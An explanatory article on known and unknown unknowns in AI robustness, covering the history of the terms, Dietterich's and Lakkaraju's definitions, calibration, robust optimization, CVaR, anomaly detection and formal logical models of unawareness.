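# Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in robust AI

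## What the two terms mean and where they come from

In artificial intelligence, a known unknown is something that a system represents as uncertain, usually with a probability. An unknown unknown is something outside the system's model, so the system can be wrong without its output showing any uncertainty. Defence engineers used both terms decades before AI researchers borrowed them, and AI researchers have used "unknown unknown" to mean two different things.

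Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, illustrate the idea with a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its training photographs show black dogs, and cats that are white or brown. The program has several features to go on: colour, the shape of the nose and eyes, whether there are whiskers. But in those photographs colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so training may well settle on colour and ignore the rest. Then someone submits a photograph of a white dog, and the program labels it a cat with high confidence. (The case is an illustration, though the same researchers also tested a search algorithm on real dog and cat images.)

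The program's *model* is whatever it computes with in place of the world. Here it is a function that takes a photograph x and returns a label and a number s between 0 and 1, which is the model's *confidence* in the label. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat everything else about the model as a black box, because people who rely on such systems in courts and hospitals often can't see inside them. To find out whether a label is right, they need an oracle, usually a person, who supplies the true label o(x). They define a high-confidence error as any x for which the label differs from o(x) and s is greater than a chosen threshold t. If t is 0.9, a wrong label with confidence 0.95 counts, but one with confidence 0.85 does not. The same mistake can therefore be an unknown unknown in one study and a known unknown in another, depending on the t each study chooses.

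*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so a calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. Calibration only partly protects against confident mistakes. Because it is an average, it can hide a blind spot, meaning a region of inputs where the model systematically makes high-confidence errors. Suppose the program labels 10,000 photographs, each with confidence 0.99, and calls all 100 white dogs among them cats. If every other label is right, its accuracy is 99%, and it is perfectly calibrated despite mislabeling every white dog. Calibration also depends on the population of inputs as well as the model. If the same program is used at a kennel where a fifth of the photographs show white dogs, its accuracy drops to 80% while its confidence stays at 0.99, so it is overconfident by 19 percentage points.

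The white dog belongs to a category on the program's list, but in an *open world*, objects, events or categories can turn up that the designers never listed. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives an example from Oregon State University, where Dietterich's group wanted to judge the health of streams by counting the small creatures that live in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (biological groups such as species), and a classifier learned to tell the taxa apart with about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net in a stream also brings up leaves and trash. The classifier assigns one of its 54 labels to everything in the net. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use it until it dealt with that problem.

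### The phrase before AI researchers used it

The nearest older idea is the economist Frank Knight's. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. His distinction differs from the later one between known and unknown unknowns, because a person who cannot measure the probabilities of the outcomes can still list them. An entrepreneur who cannot estimate the odds of a new product's success still knows that it may fail, which makes its failure a known unknown.

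The American weapons industry came closer. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the history of the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, recounts a 1968 study that the Aerospace Industries Association sponsored. Contractors were trying to explain why their projects kept running over budget. One participant, Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, argued that a contractor faces two kinds of technical unknown. Some he is aware of and believes he can solve, and he can estimate what they will cost with considerable precision. Then there are "unanticipated unknowns", whose cost he cannot estimate at all. Drake's example was the brakes of the C-5A transport aircraft: the standard carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, and the engineers had to develop brakes made of beryllium. He also reported that every project the association reviewed had needed substantial technical revision during engineering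 development. (This was, of course, a convenient thing for a contractor to find.)

The modern phrase was in use by 1971. That December, Gilbert Fitzhugh, chairman of a presidential panel on defence, told a Senate committee that research engineers can plan for some unknowns from experience, but that there always seem to be surprises, "unknown unknowns, familiarly known as unk-unks". *You can’t place a price on an unknown* (2021), an Acquisition Talk blog post on defence procurement, reproduces his testimony.

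Donald Rumsfeld did not invent the phrase "known unknowns" and never claimed to. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he recalls first hearing a variant of it from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two men served on a commission on ballistic missile threats in the late 1990s. The phrase became famous after a press briefing on 12 February 2002, when Rumsfeld was US Secretary of Defense. According to the transcript, CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there was no evidence of a direct link. Rumsfeld replied that reports of something not having happened always interested him, then went through known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". A reporter asked whether this was an unknown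 unknown, and he declined to say. Later in the briefing, another reporter objected that the question had been about whether he knew of evidence, not about anything unknowable. The objection was fair, because the existence of unknown unknowns is not evidence for any particular one.

AI researchers came to the subject separately. In July 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave the presidential address of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. In the address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (Horvitz, 2008), he asked how computational agents could prosper despite "inescapable incompleteness in sensing, reasoning, and representation". He was later one of the four researchers who gave the white-dog example.

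### Two definitions under one name

Dietterich's 2016 AAAI presidential address focused on unknown unknowns. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) defines known unknowns as the uncertain aspects of the world that the computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as "aspects of the world that are not captured by the system's models". He uses these terms to divide the history of AI into three periods. Up to about 1984, researchers worked on known knowns, such as chess and theorem proving, where any uncertainty came from not having computed far enough. From around 1980, they took on known unknowns in problems like medical diagnosis, by listing the variables whose values are uncertain, defining a joint probability distribution over them, and conditioning on what they observed. He thinks a third period has now begun, in which systems have to act robustly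 when something is missing from the list of variables.

A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong with a missing item. Imagine a program that reads chest X-rays and lists three lung diseases, d₁, d₂ and d₃, on the assumption that every patient has exactly one of them. For an image x it works out the joint probability of each disease with that image and divides by the total:

P(d₁ | x) = P(d₁, x) / [P(d₁, x) + P(d₂, x) + P(d₃, x)]

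The patient has COVID-19, which is not on the list and is one of the novelties Dietterich mentions in his 2024 talk. Say the three joint probabilities are 0.00096, 0.00003 and 0.00001. They add up to 0.001, so after the division the program reports the first disease with confidence 0.96. There is no term for a fourth disease, so the three reported probabilities must add up to 1, however badly all three diseases fit. But if the joint probabilities were 0.00004, 0.00003 and 0.00003, the first disease would get a confidence of only 0.4. The program would then look unsure, but only about which of the three listed diseases the patient has.

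An *unmodelled situation* is one that the system's model cannot represent. Dietterich argues that every model has such gaps, because nobody can list every precondition and consequence of an action. The definition does not depend on whether the model is confident, or even on whether it is wrong.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost use the terms more narrowly in *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper that takes Rumsfeld's words as its epigraph. Their example is a firm that scores web pages for hate speech so that its clients' advertisements do not appear beside it. Such pages make up less than 0.1% of the web, and when the system passes one as harmless, the firm usually never finds out. The standard way to look for errors was to have people label the pages on which the model was least certain. That makes sense for fine-tuning the model, but Attenberg and colleagues objected that such methods "look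 exactly where we don't want to look". A page with a middling score is a known unknown, because the score already shows that the model is uncertain. Unknown unknowns are cases where the model is confident and wrong, such as a page of hate speech that it confidently scores as harmless. Attenberg and colleagues paid people to hunt for these cases in a game, and found many more of them than ordinary sampling did.

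Lakkaraju and colleagues adopted this second definition for the white dog. It applies to a single prediction, and anyone with a confidence threshold and an oracle can check it. Dietterich's definition applies to the relation between a model and the world before the model makes any prediction. No number of labelled predictions can show whether it is met, because one has to describe the missing thing in terms that the model lacks. Lakkaraju and colleagues also define known unknowns differently from Dietterich. For them, a known unknown is a low-confidence prediction that is also wrong. Dietterich does not require an error, so a diagnosis made with 60% confidence is about a known unknown even if it proves correct.

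Neither kind of unknown unknown implies the other, as a table with one example or more in every cell makes plain.

| | High-confidence error | No high-confidence error |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can represent the situation** | A white dog: "dog" is on the list and whiskers are among the features, but the label is "cat" at 0.99 | A blurred photograph of a black dog: "dog" at 0.55, a known unknown |
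| **Unmodelled situation** | A COVID-19 patient's X-ray: one of the three listed diseases at 0.96 | The same X-ray with the top answer at 0.4; or an elephant with wings, which gets the label "elephant" |

The winged elephant example comes from Dietterich's 2024 talk. He argues that image classifiers respond mainly to the presence of features they learned in training, so the elephant's head and legs produce the label and the wings have no effect. The label is right by luck, but ignoring the wings would matter a good deal if the question were whether a fence would hold the animal.

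Whether the white dog is inside the model is debatable, because a function that uses only colour treats a white dog and a white cat alike and so may be unable to represent the difference. It depends on whether "the model" means the features and categories available to it or the function that training produced. In the example, the features are fixed in advance and include whiskers and nose shape, which puts the white dog inside the model. This is much less clear for a deep neural network, which learns its own features and tends to learn only those that separate the listed classes.

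Lakkaraju and colleagues' use of "unknown unknowns" needs the more generous reading. Although their description of confident errors as "rooted in model incompleteness" sounds like Dietterich, their search method assumes that the available features can distinguish the different sorts of error, and that biased training data merely kept the model from using those features. They point out that without this assumption, no algorithm would do better than blind search. Their method therefore applies to high-confidence errors that someone could describe using the available features. Success on those errors is little evidence about situations for which the data contain no feature.

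Dietterich separates places where a model is "explicitly incorrect" from aspects of the world that are unmodelled. He groups the former with the known unknowns because a model of them exists. A rule that white animals are cats is an incorrect model, so the white dog is arguably a known unknown in his scheme, even though the other literature uses it as the standard example of an unknown unknown.

### What the system lacks and what its designers missed

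Rumsfeld's "we" was a single party, but an AI system involves at least two, the system and the people who built it, and each may know things the other doesn't. In a 2024 talk, Dietterich described this as four nested regions. The task is at the centre. The modelled universe surrounds it and contains everything the system's categories and features can express. The known universe extends further, to everything the designer knows about, and the possible universe beyond that is presumably unlimited. In a narrow system, the modelled universe is no larger than the task.

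Designers know about many things that their system cannot represent. Entomologists expect leaves in the stream sample, for example, but the classifier has no label for them. Leaves are therefore unmodelled, though the designers can photograph some and add a class. In 2018, by contrast, COVID-19 was unknown to designers as well as their systems, and nobody could have collected X-rays of it. Designers can prepare for that kind of gap only with general measures, such as an alarm for anything that looks unfamiliar.

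The white dog fits neither description. The model's designers know that white dogs exist, and its features can represent one, but the designers failed to foresee an effect of their choice of photographs. Attenberg and colleagues do not separate this kind of failure from failing to consider a case at all when they ask whether the model misses some sort of hate speech because its builders did not consider it. That will often be the right diagnosis, but builders can also consider a case and still give the model data from which it learns the wrong pattern.

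Researchers in open-set recognition build classifiers meant to reject categories absent from training. They sort classes into four types by what the designers supplied. Known known classes have labelled examples, and known unknown classes have examples that serve only as "none of the above". Unknown known classes have a description but no examples, and unknown unknown classes have neither.

Large language models do not fit neatly into the picture of nested regions. Dietterich draws their modelled universe as nearly identical to the known universe, but cautions that what they have learned may be unreliable. A model trained on a large share of the world's public text can represent many things that none of its engineers ever thought of, so designers' failure to foresee a situation no longer implies that the system cannot represent it. Some situations are still unmodelled, such as a disease that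 emerges after training. For most questions people ask such a model, though, the more likely problem is probably a confident mistake about something it can represent.

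## The argument that no AI system's model is complete

Dietterich argued in his 2016 address that nobody can model everything, and that trying to would be a bad idea even if somebody could. An engineer who finds leaves in a stream sample can add a class for leaves, but by Dietterich's argument, no number of such repairs would make the model complete.

The first reason comes from researchers who wrote logical rules for actions and found that nobody can list all of an action's preconditions. They named this the *qualification problem*. A car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in its tailpipe, and a rule about potatoes doesn't cover rags or packed snow. The *ramification problem* is that nobody can list all of an action's consequences either. Starting the car also warms the garage and may wake a cat asleep under the hood.

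Dietterich argues from examples that every AI system must act on a model that is neither complete nor entirely correct. This holds for systems that act in a world their designers did not make up, but there are exceptions. A chess program can have a complete list of the conditions for a legal move, because people invented the game and wrote the list. The first period in Dietterich's history of AI, the period of known knowns, was about worlds like that.

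His second reason is a rough law of machine learning:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

If the law is taken literally, a model ten times as complex makes ten times as many errors on the same data, or needs ten times the data to do as well as the simpler one. A model of every aspect of the world would need an impossible amount of data. The law is only a guide to the direction of the effect. Neural networks with more parameters than training examples often predict well, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. The argument also relies on data being limited, so it weakens as data accumulate, although more data would still not complete the list of things that can block a tailpipe.

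Neither reason implies that an incomplete model is dangerous. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies committee that included Dietterich, describes the heart of safety engineering as identifying every harm a system could cause. If the qualification problem is real, nobody has ever done that. Yet the report also puts the risk of a fatal accident on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, or about one in 25,000 years of daily flying. Engineers keep the risk low partly by defining the environment in which a system will operate and keeping it there, which can make an incomplete model good enough.

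Dietterich argues that optimization makes gaps in a model dangerous. The best solution to an optimization problem often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. In his 2024 talk, he called the result "robust yet fragile". Engineers reduce a design's cost and weight until it can handle every known hazard but has little margin left, and then a small change in conditions breaks it. He thinks organisms are robust in a different way. They carry two copies of most genes, often have several chemical pathways to the same molecule, and spread out over a territory so that one drought does not kill them all. Natural selection kept these organisms because their ancestors survived, whether or not they had an accurate model of anything.

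### Playing against an adversary

Dietterich's address collects eight ideas for making AI systems robust, four of them for known unknowns. The first three use an imaginary adversary who changes the numbers in the model to make the plan turn out as badly as possible.

In *robust optimization*, the planner gives each uncertain number a range and looks for the plan that does best when the adversary picks the values. Suppose a van driver has 300 minutes and each delivery should take 30, but any delivery may run over by up to 15. A driver who ignores the delays plans ten deliveries. If the adversary can delay every delivery, each takes 45 minutes and only six fit. Planning for six is very cautious, since everything rarely goes wrong at once. The planner can allow for this by giving the adversary a budget. If the delays can total at most 30 minutes, nine deliveries still fit, because 9 × 30 + 30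 = 300. By varying the budget, the planner can see how much performance the plan gives up for each degree of protection.

Some tests of automated vehicles now use the same idea. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes AdvSim, a method that starts from a recorded drive and alters the paths of nearby vehicles until the driving system does as badly as possible. Collisions rose by 376%. After retraining on the original data plus the altered cases, the system still collided in 17.7% of cases, and the paper leaves open how much additional rounds would help. AdvSim can make a modelled car swerve, but it cannot add a kind of object that the simulator lacks. Likewise, a driver's budget of delays, however large, does not cover a closed bridge if the driver's plan has no bridges in it.

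His second idea, *regularization*, turns out to be a case of the first. To stop a classifier from memorizing its training examples, engineers add a penalty for complexity, multiplied by a number λ that they usually tune by trial. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed what λ means for one kind of classifier, the linear support vector machine. It computes w · x + b from an input x and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Its loss on an example with true label y is

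max(0, 1 − y(w · x + b))

Suppose the adversary can move the training inputs by a total distance of at most λ. Moving an input by a distance d changes w · x by at most d times ‖w‖, the length of the vector w, so the adversary can raise the total loss by at most λ‖w‖. The theorem assumes that no linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, so at least one example is always on the wrong side, and the adversary can reach this maximum by moving that example the full distance λ. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus λ‖w‖, which is the penalized loss that engineers were already minimizing.

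So λ is a perturbation budget, and regularization protects against inputs that resemble the training examples with a little noise added. Xu and colleagues mention spammers who keep adjusting their messages to get past a filter. If colour is one of the features, a white dog is far from a black dog, and no sensible budget would be large enough to cover the difference.

### The worst tenth of outcomes

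The third idea concerns systems that take many actions in sequence. The standard model is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each move between states, and a reward for each step. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest average total reward. A policy with a high average can still carry a large risk of disaster, as in Dietterich's example of a conservation plan with a good expected result under which the species goes extinct a quarter of the time.

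*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) replaces the average over all outcomes with the average over the worst fraction α of them. In Dietterich's illustration, α is 0.1, and the worst 10% of outcomes under an ordinary policy have a mean of 3.06. The policy that maximizes CVaR raises this mean to 3.94, a gain of about 29%, but earns a good deal less reward in the lucky cases.

This kind of caution also protects against errors in the model, as Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) found in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. Their adversary may multiply each transition probability by some factor, as long as the new values are still probabilities and the factors along any one course of events multiply to no more than a budget η. With a budget of 10, the adversary could use factors of 2 and 5 at two successive steps, but not 10 at both. Chow and colleagues proved that the average outcome under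 the worst such interference equals the CVaR at

α = 1/η

An adversary with a budget of 10 can make a course of events at most ten times as probable. It does the most damage by multiplying the probability of the worst 10% of outcomes by 10 and reducing the probability of all others to zero. The average return is then the average over that worst 10%. The figures 3.06 and 3.94 are therefore also the average returns of the two policies when the transition probabilities are wrong in the worst way that a budget of 10 permits.

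CVaR is a strong defence against wrong probabilities, but it offers no protection against outcomes missing from the model. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, point out that multiplicative changes affect only events with a nonzero probability. If a model gives zero probability to an engine failing with a full tank and a good battery, that probability stays at zero even with a budget of a million.

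Finding the cautious policy is also harder than it first appeared. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that many others adopted, including for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Eight years later, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gave a small counterexample in which the algorithm fails, however finely one computes. A real policy must be fixed before the adversary moves, but the algorithm in effect lets the policy's actions depend on how the adversary has divided the budget, which makes the worst cases look better than they are. The calculation for a fixed policy is still correct, so the link between α and η holds. Godbout and Durand add that in some problems no single policy is best at every level of caution, and they advise training one for the desired level.

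Dietterich's fourth idea, *robust inference*, covers several techniques. One treats the model's own parameters as uncertain and assigns probabilities to them too. Another computes with a set of probability distributions instead of just one. A third, for medical and mechanical diagnosis, picks the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that further tests would not overturn. All of these would help the chest X-ray program represent its uncertainty about its three diseases more accurately, but none would add a disease missing from its model.

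### Four ideas for what the model omits

The other four ideas are for unknown unknowns in Dietterich's sense. Each might cope with what the model leaves out, or it might instead bring some part of that into the model, where the methods for known unknowns apply.

The most direct approach is to detect that the model has failed before acting on it. Learning theory guarantees a classifier's accuracy only if its inputs come from the same distribution as its training data. Dietterich's group tried an anomaly detector that checks each input and rejects any that is too unlike the training examples, with the leaves in the stream samples as a motivating case. If a system can wait, *change-point detection* is easier. It compares the latest k inputs with the k before them and raises an alarm if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. The alarm comes about k inputs late, and until then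 the system keeps using a model that no longer fits.

An alarm turns an unmodelled situation into a known unknown, but only in a thin sense, because the system represents that something is unfamiliar without representing what it is. Often that's enough, because a car can slow down and a diagnostic program can call a doctor. But the unfamiliar thing has to affect something the system measures, and a potato in the tailpipe doesn't change the fuel gauge reading. Dietterich recognized this problem, and the summary of his project for the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the work, calls for systems to consider as many variables as possible so that they notice anomalies and unknown side effects. This is in tension with his rough law that every added variable requires more data. One way to ease this tension is to keep the decision-making model small and have a separate monitor watch many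 more variables. Even then, Dietterich said in the 2025 talk that described AdvSim, no method can guarantee that it will detect all novelty.

*Causal models* represent what would happen if someone intervened, whereas ordinary statistical models record only what tends to occur together. Dietterich values them because they are compact, which helps with the rough law, and because they carry over to new settings. A causal model of the animals would connect species to the shape of the nose and treat coat colour as an accident of which animals somebody photographed, so it would probably get the white dog right. But causal models are guaranteed to carry over only if the causal variables stay the same in the new setting, which rules out a new cause. A causal model of an engine with no variable for the exhaust will be as wrong about the potato as any other model. Causal models therefore help more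 with high-confidence errors than with unmodelled situations.

In later talks, Dietterich described another use for causal models. Suppose an automated car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, so the car measures a gap of more than two metres and logs no problem. To recognize the near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put, which is a causal question. Near misses like this can expose an unlisted hazard before anyone gets hurt. Here too, the system already needs a fairly extensive model, because it has to represent what else the pedestrian could have done.

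The seventh idea, using a *portfolio* of methods, goes back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Minsky thought people were robust because they usually know several ways to do a thing, so when one fails they try another. Dietterich's main example is SATzilla, a program for satisfiability problems, which involve finding true-or-false values for many variables that together satisfy a long list of constraints. No single solver is best on every problem. SATzilla first runs one solver for five seconds and then another for two. If both fail, it computes 48 features of the problem, such as the ratio of constraints to variables, and a trained classifier uses them to choose one of seven solvers for the rest of the 20 minutes allowed. On a benchmark of hand-made problems, SATzilla solved 92%, while the best single solver managed 80%. Choosing the best solver for each problem would have solved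 them all.

SATzilla achieves a real gain of twelve percentage points without representing any uncertainty about which solver is best, but it is an odd example of robustness to the unmodelled. As Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) explain in *SATzilla*, the method takes a distribution of problems and a set of solvers as input, so the variation it handles is within a family of problems it has already sampled. Dietterich himself stresses another advantage, which is that a solver can check whether it has found a solution. Image classifiers have no such check, so ten of them trained on the photographs in which only cats are white may all label the white dog a cat.

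He also had in mind a more ambitious version, a portfolio of kinds of knowledge. Minsky's example was a toy arch, which can be described by its structure, as two upright blocks with a third lying across them, or by its function, as something that makes you change hands when you push a toy car through it. A system with both descriptions could recognize a strange arch by one when the other failed. It could also notice when the two disagreed and treat that as a warning, which it couldn't do with only one description. This comes closer to handling an unmodelled situation than anything in SATzilla, provided the descriptions don't share the same gap.

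The last idea is to *expand the model*. Dietterich's examples were Cyc, which was Doug Lenat's decades-long attempt to write down common sense, and the knowledge graphs of millions of objects and relationships that Google and other companies had built. Each addition covers something the model had left out, but it may be wrong, and inference can then spread the error until the larger model is less useful than the smaller one. He thought web search had an advantage here because millions of queries a day expose the errors.

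Detection and expansion work best together. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes Dietterich calling for an "outer loop" around a learning system. The loop detects and characterizes a novelty, then people and software collect new data, retrain the system and test it again. After one pass, an electric skateboard that a car failed to recognize becomes an ordinary category for the system. But the loop can start only after the first skateboard has appeared, and in 2025 Dietterich still described noticing and compensating for such surprises as something only humans do. A new hazard may also require much more than retraining, such as new sensors or variables that the original design had no place for.

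### Whether a large enough model could leave nothing out

A Bayesian might object that this shows only that the models are too small. If a model gives every possibility a nonzero probability, then nothing is outside it, and every unknown unknown is just a known unknown with a low probability.

The easiest way to do this is to add a catch-all. In the chest X-ray example, the joint probabilities of the three listed diseases with the image added up to 0.001, and the first disease got a confidence of 0.96. The catch-all would be a fourth entry, "something else". If its joint probability with the image is 0.001, confidence in the first disease drops to 0.48, and a doctor takes another look. If it is only 0.00001, confidence stays at 0.95 and the COVID-19 patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Choosing between these numbers requires knowing how probable this image would be if the patient had a disease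 that nobody has described, which cannot be estimated from images of the three listed diseases.

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious version in the 1960s, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Any process that a computer could simulate then has some probability from the start. But no computer can carry out the calculation, and every practical approximation leaves programs out. A machine that is a small part of the world can't hold a full model of it, and Horvitz attributed this kind of incompleteness to relatively simple reasoners being in a much larger world.

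The objector is right that any possibility somebody can describe can be added to a model, but adding it may barely change what the system does. Suppose the enlarged model gives some strange failure a probability of one in a billion. A CVaR policy with a budget of 10 guards against that probability being as high as one in a hundred million. Unless the loss is enormous, the policy will be almost exactly the one the system would have followed if the model had left the failure out. An entry is not much use without a roughly correct probability and some idea of what to do, though the idea of what to do is often easier to supply. For example, an entry for "something else" can trigger a request for help even when its probability is a guess.

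### Since "a model of almost nothing"

Dietterich said that the AI systems of 2016 failed mainly because "they have a model of almost nothing". He showed a program that had correctly captioned a photograph "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair". The program chose "sitting" because people often use the word in captions that mention cats and chairs. It had no information about how big cats are compared with chairs, or about an owner who might want the seat, so it could not predict that the cat would soon be somewhere else.

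That description no longer fits, since a current language model can explain at length why the cat will have to move. In 2024 Dietterich credited such models with a revolutionary improvement in learned representations. His example was the Onewheel, an electric board with a single fat wheel in the middle. A vision model trained on a very large and varied collection of images may never have been trained on one, but it probably has features that can represent it and distinguish it from familiar objects. The model therefore need not represent the Onewheel as a known object, and an alarm could use the difference to flag it as new. This is a large gain on the problem he raised in 2016, and it came from applying the eighth idea at a far larger scale than hand-built knowledge bases ever reached.

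*What's wrong with LLMs and what we should be building instead*, Oregon State University's announcement of a talk by Dietterich, lists the faults he finds in language models: they make false and self-contradictory statements, have poor knowledge of anything outside language, and are expensive to train and update. The first fault is the risk he attached to the eighth idea, expanding the model, because every added fact may be an error. The cost of updating slows the repair of any gap that opens after training ends.

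Incomplete models are tolerable in aircraft because engineers can keep an airliner within the conditions they designed it for. Very large AI models lack this protection. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, observes that general-purpose AI has no defined operating domain, except in narrow applications, and that frequent changes in the technology keep altering what a system does and what harm it could cause. Customers will use a general-purpose model for things its maker has not thought of, and in Dietterich's view the companies and regulators that would have to catch the resulting surprises are still poorly developed for the job.

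## Logical models of an agent unaware of a possibility

In economics and philosophy, *unawareness* means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to being unsure whether it holds. The economist Oliver Hart gave the example of planning his own home without foreseeing that city regulations could forbid a driveway where he wanted it. If he had been unsure about the regulations, he could have called the city or added a clause to his contract with the builder.

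Hart was concerned with uncertainty about the list of possibilities, but many economists have followed Knight and treated only the probabilities as uncertain, as Svetlova and van Elst recount in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (2014). Someone who knows nothing about a coin might put the chance of heads between 45% and 55% instead of at exactly 50%, but the coin still lands heads or tails.

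### Why the standard model leaves no room for unawareness

The standard model starts from a *state space* Ω, the set of all possible states of the world, each of which settles every relevant question. An *event* is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. For each state ω, P(ω) is the set of states that the person considers possible when ω is the true one. She knows an event E at ω if E holds in all of them:

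K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

K(E) is itself a set of states and therefore an event, so she can also know things about her own knowledge. K¬K(E), where ¬ means "not", is the event that she knows she does not know E.

Some economists hoped to represent unawareness just by choosing a suitable P. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, test the idea on a variation of a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog barks at human intruders, and a cat howls at intruding dogs. The intruder is a human in state a and a dog in state b, and there is no intruder in state c. Watson draws the right conclusion from a bark or a howl, but silence tells him nothing, so P(c) = {a, b, c}. His ignorance at c looks like unawareness, because he does not know that there was a human intruder and does not know that he does not know it. He still considers a possible, and in a he would know.

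The event that Watson is unaware of a human intruder is {c}. He does not know {c} in any state, so "Watson does not know {c}" is true in every state, and he knows whatever is true in every state. At c, he therefore knows that he does not know that he is unaware of a human intruder. This is a thought about a human intruder, which he is supposed not to have in mind.

Dekel and colleagues proved that no cleverer choice of P would help. They write U(E) for the event that the person is unaware of E. They leave U undefined and require only that it obey three axioms for every event E:

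- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody ever knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The plausibility of these models depends on taking "unaware" to mean that the possibility has not occurred to the agent. If somebody had asked a doctor in the 1940s what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. But nobody asked, and the possibility of such a disease did not occur to her.

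The remaining assumption concerns knowledge alone. *Necessitation* is K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the person always knows the event containing every state. That event stands for all tautologies, such as "either it rains or it doesn't". The proof is short:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)), by plausibility applied to the event U(E).
3. K(U(E)) = ∅ by KU introspection, so ¬K(U(E)) = Ω.
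4. Therefore U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
5. By necessitation ¬K(Ω) = ∅, so U(E) = ∅.

A person who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it, so she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state, and under necessitation, she knows everything that is true in every state. This is a contradiction, so she is never unaware of anything.

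Replacing necessitation with *monotonicity* gives a weaker result. Monotonicity means that if E ⊆ F then K(E) ⊆ K(F), so anyone who knows it is raining hard knows it is raining. The fourth line of the proof still holds because it does not use necessitation. Every event F lies inside Ω, so K(F) ⊆ K(Ω), and anyone who does not know Ω does not know F. Hence U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F) for every F, and a person who is unaware of even one event knows nothing. Hart is a counterexample, because he knew that he was having a house built even though he failed to foresee the regulations.

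Any K that comes from a P has both properties. Dekel and colleagues found a three-state example with neither, in which the axioms hold and the person is unaware of some things but not others. In one state, however, she knows {a, c} and is aware of {a, b, c}, yet does not know {a, b, c}. They object to this because anyone aware of an event should at least know the trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Adding this modest requirement to the three axioms brings back the result that a person unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

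### Giving the unaware person a smaller space

Dekel and colleagues traced the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. If Hart has not thought of the regulations, "the city forbids the driveway" should be neither true nor false in the states he considers possible.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) turned this diagnosis into a general model. It replaces the single state space with a lattice of spaces, ordered by how much each can express. A projection maps each richer space to each poorer one below it and erases whatever the poorer space cannot express.

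Two state spaces are enough to model Hart. Suppose the only other question is whether the builder will finish on time. The rich space has four states: (on time, allowed), (on time, forbidden), (late, allowed) and (late, forbidden). The poor space has two: (on time) and (late). Before work begins, Hart considers the two states in the poor space possible, whichever of the six states is the true one.

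Let F be the event that the city forbids the driveway. It consists of the two rich states marked "forbidden", and its negation consists of the two marked "allowed". The poor states belong to neither, because they leave the matter out. This is the departure from the standard model, where the negation of an event is everything outside it. The rest is calculation:

- K(F) is empty, because the states Hart considers possible are not in F.
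- ¬K(F) is all four rich states, because negation stays within the vocabulary of F.
- K¬K(F) is empty as well, because Hart's possible states are not among those four.

So in each of the rich states, he does not know F and does not know that he does not know it. Heifetz and colleagues define this as being unaware of F. He still knows a good deal, including that the house will be finished either on time or late.

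The 1998 proof now reaches a harmless conclusion. Its fourth line becomes "Hart does not know the four-state space", which is the trivial truth that the city either forbids or allows the driveway. He does not know it because he has not thought of the question, but he can still know every trivial truth about the questions he has thought of. Heifetz and colleagues prove that all three axioms and monotonicity hold in their model.

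If somebody asks Hart whether he has checked the regulations, the four rich states become the ones he considers possible. The driveway is then a known unknown, although he has learned no facts about the city's rules. *Information Structures with Unawareness* (Li, 2008) builds a similar model around this effect. It divides a person's information into the questions she is aware of and the answers her evidence supports. In Li's version of the story, Watson has noticed that the dog did not bark but has not thought to ask whether there was an intruder. As soon as somebody asks him, he answers that there wasn't.

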